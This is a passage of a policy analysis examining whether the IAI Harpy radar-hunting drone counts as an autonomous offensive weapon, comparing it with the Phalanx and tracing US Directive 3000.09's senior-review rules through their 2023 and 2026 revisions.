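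Independent researchers are much more cautious. Bode and Watts write that it "remains unclear" whether armed forces have fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode, and they cite the ICRC's 2021 paper. In that paper, the ICRC lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars" among the autonomous weapons already in use. This could mean that militaries have used the autonomous modes against radars, or only that they use weapons that have such modes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) is similarly ambiguous, saying that certain loitering munitions in use either are autonomous weapons or "have modes that function in this manner".

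Other ICRC statements are more direct, but none identifies a Harpy strike on a radar. ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* counts some loitering munitions among autonomous weapons, which it says militaries have generally used against clear military targets such as radars and enemy tanks. In August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), which reported the remark, adds that experts know of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon directly targeted people.

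It is uncertain whether any military has fired a Harpy in war and hit a radar. If one has, the drone almost certainly chose that radar by itself, unless it was a version modified to let an operator assign targets. Even a confirmed Harop strike would leave it unclear whether an operator or the drone had picked the target.

This difference is easy to miss in reports of the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Both sides used loitering munitions, and Brookings says Azerbaijan's were particularly successful against Armenia's older air defenses. Destroying those defenses let Azerbaijan attack tanks and other heavy equipment with much less danger to its aircraft. IAI built the Harpy for this kind of campaign, but Brookings does not say which model struck which target or whether an operator approved the attacks.

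Most reporting on the 2020 war names the Harop. Azerbaijan is also missing from SIPRI's list of Harpy buyers, although that list ends in 2005. Azerbaijan's forces reportedly kept an operator in control of the Harop in 2016, and they may have done the same in 2020. The war is therefore good evidence that loitering munitions can help break down an air defense, but not that anyone let them choose their targets.

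In May 2025 India struck air-defense radars in Pakistan. India's defense ministry announced the strikes without naming the weapon, while Pakistan's military said it had shot down Israeli-made Harops. Both governments had reasons to shape their accounts, since India wanted to show that its strikes had worked and Pakistan wanted to show that its defenses had. But Pakistan had little to gain by naming one Israeli drone instead of another.

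India has bought both the Harpy and the Harop, so Harpys could have taken part too. The 40 Harpys in SIPRI's register would have been about 25 years old by then, which makes their use less likely unless India had refurbished or replaced them. A strike on a radar does not show that a Harpy was used, because an operator can steer a Harop onto a radar by camera. Neither government's announcement established how the drones selected their targets.

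The Jerusalem Post's *IAI, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop UAVs* reported in June 2026 that Azerbaijan and India had recently used the Harpy family in battle. It gave no dates and did not distinguish between the models. This supports IAI's description of the family as "combat-proven", but does not show that the Harpy itself has succeeded in combat.

The strongest evidence that militaries accept the Harpy's autonomy is that they bought it. Unlike weapons with several modes, the standard Harpy has only one, in which it finds and attacks radars by itself. South Korea, India, China and Turkey paid for that ability, though none has publicly shown that it has used it. They may have strictly limited its use, for example to a major war, and the purchases would not show those limits.

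### The plan to sell it to the United States

On June 9, 2026, IAI and Palladyne AI announced a partnership to sell the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy to the American military. *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* (Singsit, 2026) reported that Palladyne will manufacture, integrate and market the drones. Palladyne will also adapt them to American requirements and make some components in the United States, while IAI provides engineering support and key subsystems.

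An American company now hopes to build these drones for the Pentagon, which twenty-one years earlier had punished Israel for planning to improve them for China. This fits the view that Washington objected to the customer rather than the weapon, although a company's sales plan does not show what the government thinks of the weapon.

Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, mainly argued that the partnership could supply drones much faster than a program that designed one from scratch. He also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the weapons and that their "eyes light up" at the mention of IAI. He described the drones as fairly sophisticated, unlike the cheap Iranian Shahed, which suggests that Palladyne does not expect to compete on price. Wolff was describing a customer he wanted to sell to, and The Jerusalem Post reported no American order.

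The United States could place an order without accepting automated attack, since the Pentagon could buy the Harop or Mini Harpy and require an operator to approve every strike. Buying the standard Harpy would be more significant, because it would probably have to pass senior review. It is also unclear from the companies' announcement whether adapting the Harpy to American requirements would include giving an operator control over its attacks.

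## Is the Harpy really autonomous, and is it really offensive?

The Harpy must be both autonomous and offensive to contradict the claim that militaries fully automate only defense. If it is just a slow homing missile or a defensive weapon, its buyers did not accept full automation in attack. IAI advertises the drone as "fully autonomous", but not all analysts agree.

### Automatic or autonomous?

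The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues against calling the Harpy fully autonomous. It distinguishes automatic weapons from autonomous ones. An automatic weapon can only perform a fixed sequence of functions against types of target that people chose beforehand. CEPA's examples include mines and the HARM anti-radiation missile. An autonomous weapon senses its surroundings and adapts to them, so the same input can lead to different actions. The most advanced kind would learn in the field and choose its own targets, but CEPA knows of no evidence that anyone has used such a weapon in battle.

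The Harpy does not meet this standard. People choose the patrol area, the launch time and the radio frequencies to search for. The drone then follows fixed rules, does not learn and cannot change its mission. CEPA concludes that the drone's behavior is predictable but accepts that it could still cause collateral damage.

This description of the Harpy is accurate, but it mostly concerns how simple the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz argue that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: how much control a person keeps, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. A mechanical thermostat is far simpler than one that learns its owner's habits, yet both can heat a house unsupervised. Similarly, the Harpy's rules can be simple without a person picking the radar it attacks.

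The Harpy can be autonomous even though people wrote its rules. Bode and Watts reproduce a five-step scale of human control, from a person deliberating over each target to a system that attacks without direct human involvement. Even at the last step, the system selects targets using profiles that people programmed in advance. If human programming were enough to make a weapon non-autonomous, no weapon could reach that step.

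CEPA's argument from predictability is better, but it applies more to the Harpy's targeting rule than to what the drone ends up hitting. Suppose a crew programs a Harpy to attack one model of radar, and the patrol area contains three of them. One belongs to an enemy missile battery, another stands beside a village, and friendly troops have captured the third. The crew can be confident that the drone will dive on a radar of that model, but they can't predict which one from the rule alone, because that depends on which radar is transmitting when the drone comes within range. Bode and Watts quote the advocacy group Article 36, which argues that a weapon becomes less predictable as it operates over a larger area and for longer.

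Bode and Watts add that a target profile can only approximate what the user wants to hit. A Harpy crew wants to destroy enemy air defenses, but the drone attacks anything that transmits like an air-defense radar. Bode and Watts also suspect that calling a weapon "automated" rather than "autonomous" is partly a political choice, because "automated" sounds more familiar and predictable. They doubt anyone can draw a clear line between the two, and prefer to call all such weapons "sensor-based".

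CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* uses two standards of autonomy. It calls the American definition "functional, not physical" because that definition depends on the human's role in choosing targets. It also says that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, meaning a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike. The Harpy meets the functional definition but not the stricter one, since people plan its route and it has only one way to strike.

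A stricter definition of autonomy, like the one Britain once used, would not save the claim that militaries fully automate only defense, because it would exclude the Phalanx too. The Phalanx does not learn or plan, yet when Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that the Pentagon had been using autonomous systems for decades, she gave it as an example, DefenseScoop reported. The claim needs a definition that includes the Phalanx but excludes the Harpy, and a definition based on the machine's complexity does not do that.

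### Applying the American definitions

The American definitions depend on who selects the target. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". When a Harpy searches for radars at unknown locations, no person identifies the individual radar, and the crew may not know whether there is one in the area.

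A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The best argument for putting the Harpy in this category is that its crew could say it selected all radars of certain types in the patrol area as a group.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the directive's glossary. The glossary defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. The Harpy's emitter library is a list of types, so choosing entries from it does not select a specific target group.

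The directive does not specify whether a type of target becomes a group once the crew draws a boundary around it, but its examples are all groups that somebody could point to before attacking. A commander who has found a flotilla knows roughly how many ships are in it, whereas a patrol area might contain five radars or none, and the number changes as trucks drive in and out. If a boundary were enough, the sentence excluding types of target would exclude almost nothing, because every weapon has a limited range.

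A Harpy crew could still plan a mission that was close to semi-autonomous. Suppose intelligence officers locate an air-defense battalion with four radars. The crew draws a tight patrol area around it, loads only those radars' signals and limits the search to 20 minutes. The crew has then selected a specific group of targets, and the drone only waits for one of the four to transmit.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets that an operator selected. The Harpy on this mission seems to fit both definitions, so the directive does not clearly settle the case. Scharre and Horowitz proposed wording that would avoid the overlap by also defining autonomous weapons by their intended use, which is to engage targets that no human has specifically decided to attack. Under their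 wording, the mission against the known battalion would be semi-autonomous and an open-ended search would be autonomous.

Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That caution makes sense for a mission against a known battalion, but it seems excessive for the kind IAI advertises, in which the crew has no prior intelligence on the target's location. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive to specific weapons.

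### Why homing missiles remain semi-autonomous

Homing missiles are a problem for any definition of autonomous weapons based on selecting targets. A fire-and-forget missile finds its target with its own seeker, and the crew may have no way to call it back. Some critics say such a missile "selects" its target. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, if so, autonomous weapons have existed since World War II and the current debate is unwarranted.

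The directive classifies a homing munition as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. The space the seeker can search at that moment is called its "acquisition basket".

Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with an example from air combat. A pilot who cannot see an enemy aircraft but has radar data on it decides to attack and fires a missile. The missile has no information about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, then turns on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. The pilot therefore has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the area the seeker searches.

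The clause works only if a person has chosen a target and can keep other targets out of the seeker's view. Both conditions usually hold when a crew fires an anti-radiation missile at a known radar site. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a HARM stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes at its maximum range, so it is useful only if the crew aims it at a specific radar.

A Harpy on an open-ended search meets neither condition. The crew has not chosen a particular radar, so no procedure could ensure that only the chosen one was in view. The seeker also stays on for hours as the drone moves around.

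A rough calculation shows how much harder it would be to keep unexpected radars out of the Harpy's view than out of a missile's. The chance that one will start transmitting in the search area depends on the size of the area and how long the search lasts, so multiplying the two gives a crude measure of exposure. The table below uses this measure to compare the missile and the Harpy NG from the earlier example.

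| | Area | Time | Area × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 80 km² | 2 minutes | About 2.7 km²-hours |
| Harpy, full search | 4,000 km² | 7 hours 20 minutes | About 29,000 km²-hours |
| Harpy, half-hour search | 4,000 km² | 30 minutes | 2,000 km²-hours |

The Harpy's exposure is about 11,000 times the missile's on a full search and 750 times on a half-hour search. These figures depend on invented assumptions and cover only radars that start transmitting during the search. For radars already transmitting when the search begins, the Harpy's exposure would be about 50 times the missile's, which is the ratio of the two areas. Even so, it is hard to see how one clause could cover both weapons.

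Whether a person selected the target also depends on how the crew uses the weapon. A pilot has a weaker claim to have selected it if he fires an anti-radiation missile toward a place where a radar might switch on, without having found one, and a Harpy crew has a stronger claim if it attacks a known battery. But militaries would have little reason to buy a drone that can search for hours if crews only used it against radars they had already found.

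### Four meanings of "offensive"

People use the word "offensive" in at least four ways, and the same weapon can be offensive in one sense and defensive in another. The Harpy may seem obviously offensive because it flies into enemy territory and blows up equipment, but whether it is depends on which sense is meant.

Sometimes "offensive" refers to who started the war. If one country invades another, everything the invader does is part of an offensive war, including shooting down missiles aimed at its ships. This meaning is important when judging governments, but it does not distinguish one weapon from another, because the same Harpy would be offensive or defensive depending on which side used it.

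"Offensive" can also describe the purpose of a campaign, such as seizing territory rather than holding it. A Phalanx gun can serve an offensive campaign by protecting a ship that is carrying troops to an invasion. A Harpy can serve a defensive one if an invaded country uses it to help clear a path for aircraft attacking the invader's supply lines.

A third use concerns where the weapon goes. The Phalanx stays on its ship and can hit only what comes near, whereas a Harpy can patrol about 200 kilometers from its launcher. This separates the two weapons fairly well, although a ship can carry its Phalanx into enemy waters, and an army can send a Harpy over its own territory after an enemy has occupied it.

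Finally, a weapon may be defensive because it responds to an attack already under way. The Phalanx engages only objects on a collision course with whatever it protects. But the Harpy attacks a radar that matches its library whether or not anyone is shooting.

| Meaning | Ship's automatic gun (Phalanx) | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the war | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |
| Purpose of the campaign | Can serve either | Can serve either, but suited to opening the way for air attacks |
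| Where the weapon goes | Stays on the ship | Usually flies over enemy territory |
| Whether it answers an attack under way | Yes | Only by coincidence |

The claim that militaries fully automate only defense relies on the last of these meanings. The usual argument for automating the Phalanx is that an incoming missile is seconds away, which is equally true when the ship belongs to an invader. The Pentagon's directive uses a similar idea. It exempts from senior review supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles, but only if they "intercept" attempted attacks. The Harpy does not intercept attacks, so it is offensive in the sense the claim relies on.

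### Does protecting aircraft make the Harpy defensive?

One can reasonably argue that the Harpy is defensive, because destroying an air defense radar can save aircrews' lives. A missile battery may need its radar to guide a missile to an aircraft, so the radar is arguably part of the attack. Hitting it would be much like shooting down the missile, only one step earlier.

The argument that the Harpy is defensive is most convincing when one is already overhead as a battery opens fire on an aircraft. If the drone destroys the radar in time, it may save the pilot, and it will have responded to an attack under way.

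However, the Harpy can dive without such an attack. It could hit a radar that was only scanning the sky when no friendly aircraft were flying. A crew could reduce this problem by loading only the signals that radars emit when they are guiding missiles. A match would then be much better evidence of an attack, and the Harpy would be about as similar to the Phalanx as it could be. But a match would still not show whether the battery was firing at friendly aircraft, firing at someone else or running a test.

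The argument also leaves out why the aircraft is in danger. Often its own side has sent it into defended airspace to attack something. The radar's operators would say, with at least as much justification, that they are defending themselves. If protecting one's own forces makes a weapon defensive, then both the missile battery and the drone attacking it are defensive.

The bigger problem is that the same reasoning applies to almost any target. If destroying a radar is defensive because it protects aircraft, then so is destroying the missile launcher next to it, the truck that delivers the missiles, the depot that stores them and the factory that makes them. Sinking a warship protects one's own ships, and shelling a barracks protects the soldiers who would otherwise fight the troops inside. Armed forces attack most targets because those targets help the enemy fight. Nearly every strike would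 be defensive on this definition, so the claim that militaries automate only defense would rule out almost nothing.

Someone could avoid this result by requiring that a target be taking part in an attack at the time. This requirement is sensible, but it brings back the test that the Harpy meets only by coincidence.

Militaries do not seem to need to interpret the suppression of enemy air defenses as defensive. American air doctrine classifies it as "offensive counterair", along with attacks on enemy airfields. That label does not settle what "offensive" should mean, but it suggests that an air force can want to protect its pilots and still regard the mission as an attack.

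### Do other traits explain acceptance better?

If some militaries accept both the Phalanx and the Harpy, the reason may be something the weapons share, such as their limited area of operation or the choice of objects as targets. These features also help to justify point defense. Scharre and Horowitz point out that supervised defensive weapons have a further safeguard because their operators are on the same base or vehicle and can physically switch them off.

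| Trait | Ship's automatic gun (Phalanx) | Harpy | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive signal | Yes, the target's speed and course | Yes, the radar's transmissions | Yes |
| Object as target | Yes, though an aircraft may have people aboard | Yes, though a radar may have a crew | Yes |
| Bounded area | Yes, close to the ship | Yes, but possibly thousands of square kilometers | Partly |
| Operator can stop it | Yes | Not in the standard version | No |
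| Only seconds to respond | Yes | No, the crew plans the mission in advance | No |
| Answers an attack under way | Yes | Only by coincidence | No |

Both weapons clearly rely on a distinctive signal and target an object. The bounded area is a weaker similarity because every weapon has some limit on where it can go, so a boundary explains little unless it is small. Scharre and Horowitz assign a different level of risk to a weapon that can patrol a wide area than to one that stays in a limited space.

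Defensive weapons are more closely supervised than the Harpy, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the operator of a fast defensive weapon may only be able to stop it after the first wrong shot. A single Harpy has one warhead, so there would be no second strike to stop. But a full battery can launch 54 drones, and if they all have the same error in their libraries, the crew can't call back the other 53 after the first one hits the wrong radar.

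The evidence suggests that militaries are uncomfortable with automatic guns that defend a border against people, though they should be comfortable with them if defense were what mattered. The maker of the Super aEgis II sentry gun says that all its users require a person to authorize firing. Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting reports about whether another South Korean sentry robot could fire without authorization. The Pentagon's exemption for local defense covers only equipment and other objects as targets, so even under American policy a defensive purpose is not sufficient.

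IAI makes both the Harpy, whose standard version needs no operator, and the Harop, which has an operator to pick out silent targets by camera. Both drones are for attack, so the difference between attack and defense cannot explain why only the Harop has an operator. A possible explanation is that silent targets emit no radar signal for a drone to home in on. Consistent with this, any autonomous mode the Harop has is apparently only for hunting air defenses. But the Harop came later, and its customers may simply have wanted more control.

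Another weapon that fits is the encapsulated torpedo mine, which waits underwater until a passing ship activates it, then releases a torpedo that homes in on a target. Scharre and Horowitz listed one such mine, the PMK-2, alongside the Harpy as a rare example of a fully autonomous weapon, and reported that Russia and China had it in service. Like the Harpy, it attacks without a person choosing the particular target. It is less clearly offensive than the Harpy, though, because it stays in one place until it fires and a navy could use it to protect its own coast.

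CEPA expects militaries to automate attacks mainly where they have reliable data, can easily distinguish military targets from civilian ones and face a low risk of collateral damage. Its examples include suppressing enemy air defenses and combat between aircraft. This is an analyst's forecast, so it does not show what armed forces have accepted, but none of these conditions requires the weapon to be defensive.

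Other cases fit less well. Fortem's customers insist on a human in the loop for drones that catch other drones, which neither the drones' defensive role nor the shared traits would lead us to expect. The British Brimstone missile can search an area for armored vehicles, which are harder to recognize than a transmitting radar. This suggests that a very distinctive signal is not essential, and that whether the target is an object or a person may matter more.

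It is also hard to tell whether militaries approve of automating attacks on radars or merely find them easy to automate. A radar's distinctive signal makes the weapon simpler to build and some mistakes less likely, so it could encourage automation for either reason. Whether a weapon is defensive probably still matters too. A simple machine can recognize both incoming missiles and transmitting radars, yet far more countries have automated defenses against the missiles than have bought the Harpy. This is most likely because missile defense leaves little time for a person to choose the target, while a commander planning an attack can usually wait for one to do so.

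## Do US rules reserve full automation for defense?

US policy makes approval easier for some defensive weapons, but it does not reserve full automation for them. Directive 3000.09, the fullest public rule that gives defense a special status, exempts an autonomous weapon that can kill or destroy from senior review only if the weapon is used for defense. A radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would need that review, but the directive does not prohibit such drones.

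### Which weapons avoid senior review

The Department of Defense directive of 2023 requires senior review for autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode, unless their intended use fits an exemption. The following do not need it:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, as long as they have no mode intended to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms (such as ships, aircraft and vehicles) by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. They may target only materiel.
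- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

An automatic gun guarding a base therefore still needs senior review if no operator can stop it, or if it selects people as targets.

Some exempt weapons, however, do not defend anything. A drone that flies unsupervised into enemy territory, finds radars by itself and jams them is exempt if jamming counts as non-lethal and non-kinetic. The same drone with an explosive warhead is not exempt. This suggests that the Pentagon also considered how much damage a mistake could do.

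The directive does not apply to mines, so an encapsulated torpedo mine like the PMK-2 might be exempt from the review, even though it attacks ships that no person has selected.

### Two weapons on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. The table below applies it to a new drone that works like the standard Harpy and a new ship's gun that works like the Phalanx.

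| Question | Radar-hunting drone | Ship's automatic gun |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior review cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, and targets only materiel? | No | Yes |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and targets only materiel? | No | Not needed |
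| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | No | Not needed |
| Result | Senior review before development and again before fielding | Ordinary approval process |

On the first question, the drone might pass if the Pentagon intended it only to attack radars that a crew had already located, but not if the Pentagon intended it for open-ended searches. On the second question, the drone targets materiel, but no operator can stop it and it does not intercept attacks.

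The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed platforms. It requires only that the weapon be used for "defending" them, and does not mention intercepting anything. The Pentagon could, for example, buy a radar-hunting drone with a data link that lets an operator call off each dive, and send it ahead of surveillance drones to destroy the radars threatening them. The weapon would be operator-supervised and would attack only equipment, and the Pentagon could describe its mission as defending the surveillance drones. Read literally, the directive might not require senior review.

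The Pentagon may well have meant something narrower, such as a robot boat shooting down a missile aimed at it. But one could still argue from the wording that attacking a radar is defensive because it protects aircraft. The standard Harpy would not qualify for this exemption, because nobody can call it off.

A radar-hunting drone that the Pentagon develops and then fields needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must both approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

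A finished drone bought from abroad might need only the review before fielding, because the Pentagon would not be developing it. Whether this applies to the Harpys that Palladyne hopes to sell could depend on whether adapting them to American requirements counts as formal development. After approval, a substantial change to the drone's algorithms, missions or targets would require a new review. Adding a few radars to its library probably would not count as substantial, but enabling it to recognize trucks by camera probably would.

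The review also starts fairly late. For major programs, formal development begins only after the early technology work, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Engineers could therefore build a prototype and fly it in an exercise before any of these officials had to approve it.

The ship's gun needs neither round of review, but its program must document why it is exempt. The military services submit the weapons that need review, and they can ask a working group of officials for advice on doubtful cases. This gives a service some room to classify its own weapon favorably. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, so the Navy would need that approval before setting the gun to hunt for trucks on shore.

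### What the reviewers must verify

Before development, the three officials must verify that the weapon's design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement probably does not rule out the Harpy. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and explains that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A Harpy crew makes such decisions before launch.

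The officials must also verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. A Harpy could meet this requirement by staying in its programmed area and destroying itself at the end of the search. The officials would presumably want evidence that it stays in that area when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

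The design and the plan for using the weapon must also account for risks to non-targets, which is a more difficult requirement. The crew can reduce the risk of hitting a friendly radar or nearby civilians by drawing a smaller patrol area, shortening the search or loading fewer signals, but each step makes the drone less useful. The directive gives no number for acceptable risk, so the officials would have to decide how much to accept.

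The development review also covers safety features, cybersecurity, plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials check that the weapon has been tested realistically, including against enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check the operators' training, the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service and the final legal review.

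The standard Harpy might not meet one of the fielding requirements, which is that a weapon must give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The Harpy has no data link, so after launch it cannot report its status and its crew cannot turn it off. The officials might decide that feedback and controls before launch are enough. If they required a data link, the review would limit full autonomy by turning the Harpy into a supervised weapon.

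Most of these requirements also apply to weapons that do not need senior review. The ship's gun must allow appropriate human judgment, undergo realistic testing, keep its attacks within suitable limits and pass a legal review. The main difference is that top officials must personally be satisfied that the drone meets the requirements.

They can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that criticized the directive as inadequate, regards the waiver as a loophole. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The Pentagon would most want a radar-hunting drone in a war against a country with strong air defenses, which is also when it could most easily claim urgent need.

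### How the rule changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive made supervised defensive weapons easier to approve and required two rounds of senior review for a weapon like the Harpy. The 2023 revision kept this structure but changed several details.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What exempt weapons may defend | Crewed platforms and staffed installations | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
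| Where the defensive weapon may be | On the platform, for platform defense | On the platform or elsewhere on a network |
| Permitted targets for exempt defensive weapons | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Limits on attacks | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Separate check on risks to non-targets | No | Yes |
| Waiver of the legal review | Ruled out | Not ruled out |

The revision made autonomous defense easier to approve. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Under the old text, the robot's automatic self-defense would have needed senior review because it had no crew to protect. The newer exemption applies even when no crew is at risk, although saving a crew's lives is one of the better reasons for automating defense.

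The 2023 text is somewhat stricter for a drone like the Harpy. It adds a limit on area, which matters more for a loitering munition than for a gun fixed to a ship, because a time limit alone would do little to contain a drone that can search thousands of square kilometers. The check on non-targets also addresses one of the Harpy's main weaknesses.

The 2012 edition let the deputy secretary waive everything in the senior review except the legal review. The 2023 edition drops that exception, but the change probably matters less than it seems to, because another part of the edition still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver does not mention that part.

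The 2023 edition also drops a rule about lost communications. The old rule required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not start choosing new targets if it lost contact with its operator. A weapon intended to choose new targets after losing contact would still need senior review, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the old rule also covered weapons that might do so by accident, and the 2023 edition covers accidents only through its general requirements on safety and testing.

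The drafters also reworded the exemptions. The 2012 text specified what supervised defensive weapons "may be used" for, which could suggest that other uses were forbidden. The 2023 text instead lists weapons that do not require senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

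### Is the review paperwork or a deterrent?

Even if the directive bans nothing, the review might be so demanding that nobody proposes an autonomous weapon for attack. The defensive condition would then still limit what the Pentagon does. Or the difference between attack and defense might only determine how many signatures a weapon needs.

The wording supports the paperwork interpretation, because nothing on the reviewers' list requires the weapon to be defensive. If a Harpy met the standards on testing, human judgment and risk, the directive would give the reviewers no grounds to reject it just because it is an offensive weapon.

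Whether the rule deters autonomy depends more on how people in the Pentagon respond to it. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS described the review as "incredibly rigorous". A program manager who could build a radar-hunting drone with or without an operator approving each strike would avoid senior review by including the operator. The autonomous version would need three senior officials to agree twice, and a refusal in the second round would come after the program had paid for development. Even a manager with no moral objection to autonomy might therefore include the operator.

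Just Security reports that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they could operate fully autonomously. The review may be one reason, but commanders may also want to keep control for its own sake. Removing a policy limit is easier than adding a missing capability, because it takes a decision and perhaps a change to a software setting rather than a new weapon.

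The public record of reviews is limited. By 2019, almost seven years after the first directive, no weapon had been required to undergo senior review, according to a statement cited by Breaking Defense. The review may have deterred people from building weapons that would require it. It could also be that no one wanted to build one, or that programs found ways to qualify for an exemption.

Confusion may have deterred people too. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that it did not explain how to go through the review or whom to contact. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, many people, even inside the Pentagon, wrongly believed that the directive banned some weapons. Engineers are unlikely to propose a weapon they think is illegal to develop, so this confusion would have reduced the number of autonomous weapons even if the Pentagon's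 leaders did not object to them.

The 2023 revision set out the process more clearly and created the working group to help. If confusion had been the main obstacle, we would expect more applications since then. But the Pentagon was still saying little about its reviews in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, so it is unclear whether there have been any. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. They have said that it may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

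The annual reports that Congress now requires also may not show whether the review has discouraged autonomous weapons for attack. They cover approvals and deployments, but the best evidence would be proposals that officials rejected, or that engineers withdrew or redesigned to avoid the review. The review has plausibly discouraged some of these weapons, but the public evidence is too weak to show that it has, or how strongly.

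### The 2026 rewrite

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI model suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of full autonomy, but not that it had a particular weapon in mind.

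On June 5, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention senior review or the exemptions for defense. The Pentagon could therefore comply by leaving the flowchart as it is, by adding exemptions for some attacks or by dropping senior review.

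A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or local civilians. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces or close its airspace to them. With a radar-hunting drone, for example, an enemy could try to imitate a hostile radar's signal near a friendly base. Gallego objected to poor testing and haste, but he did not ask the Pentagon to confine autonomy to defense.

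Gallego asked for answers by June 26. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the news site NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if it means that an operator must approve each target, since the directive includes a process for authorizing weapons that don't require such approval. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

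The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed something similar in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10. The draft would put the existing review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require that autonomous weapons allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

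If Congress passed these requirements and applied them to each weapon after launch, they would restrict the Harpy more than the current directive does. The standard Harpy would not meet them because nobody can supervise it or call it off. A version with a data link could meet them and still choose which radars to attack. The law would then distinguish weapons by whether they are supervised, and would allow supervised weapons for either attack or defense. However, the requirements were in a committee's draft, which Congress could change or reject.

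Meanwhile, the Pentagon treated counter-drone defenses more favorably than autonomous weapons for attack, which programs must justify in senior review. In a memo dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", which makes them account for holding up a defensive weapon (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The order covers counter-drone weapons whether or not they are autonomous.

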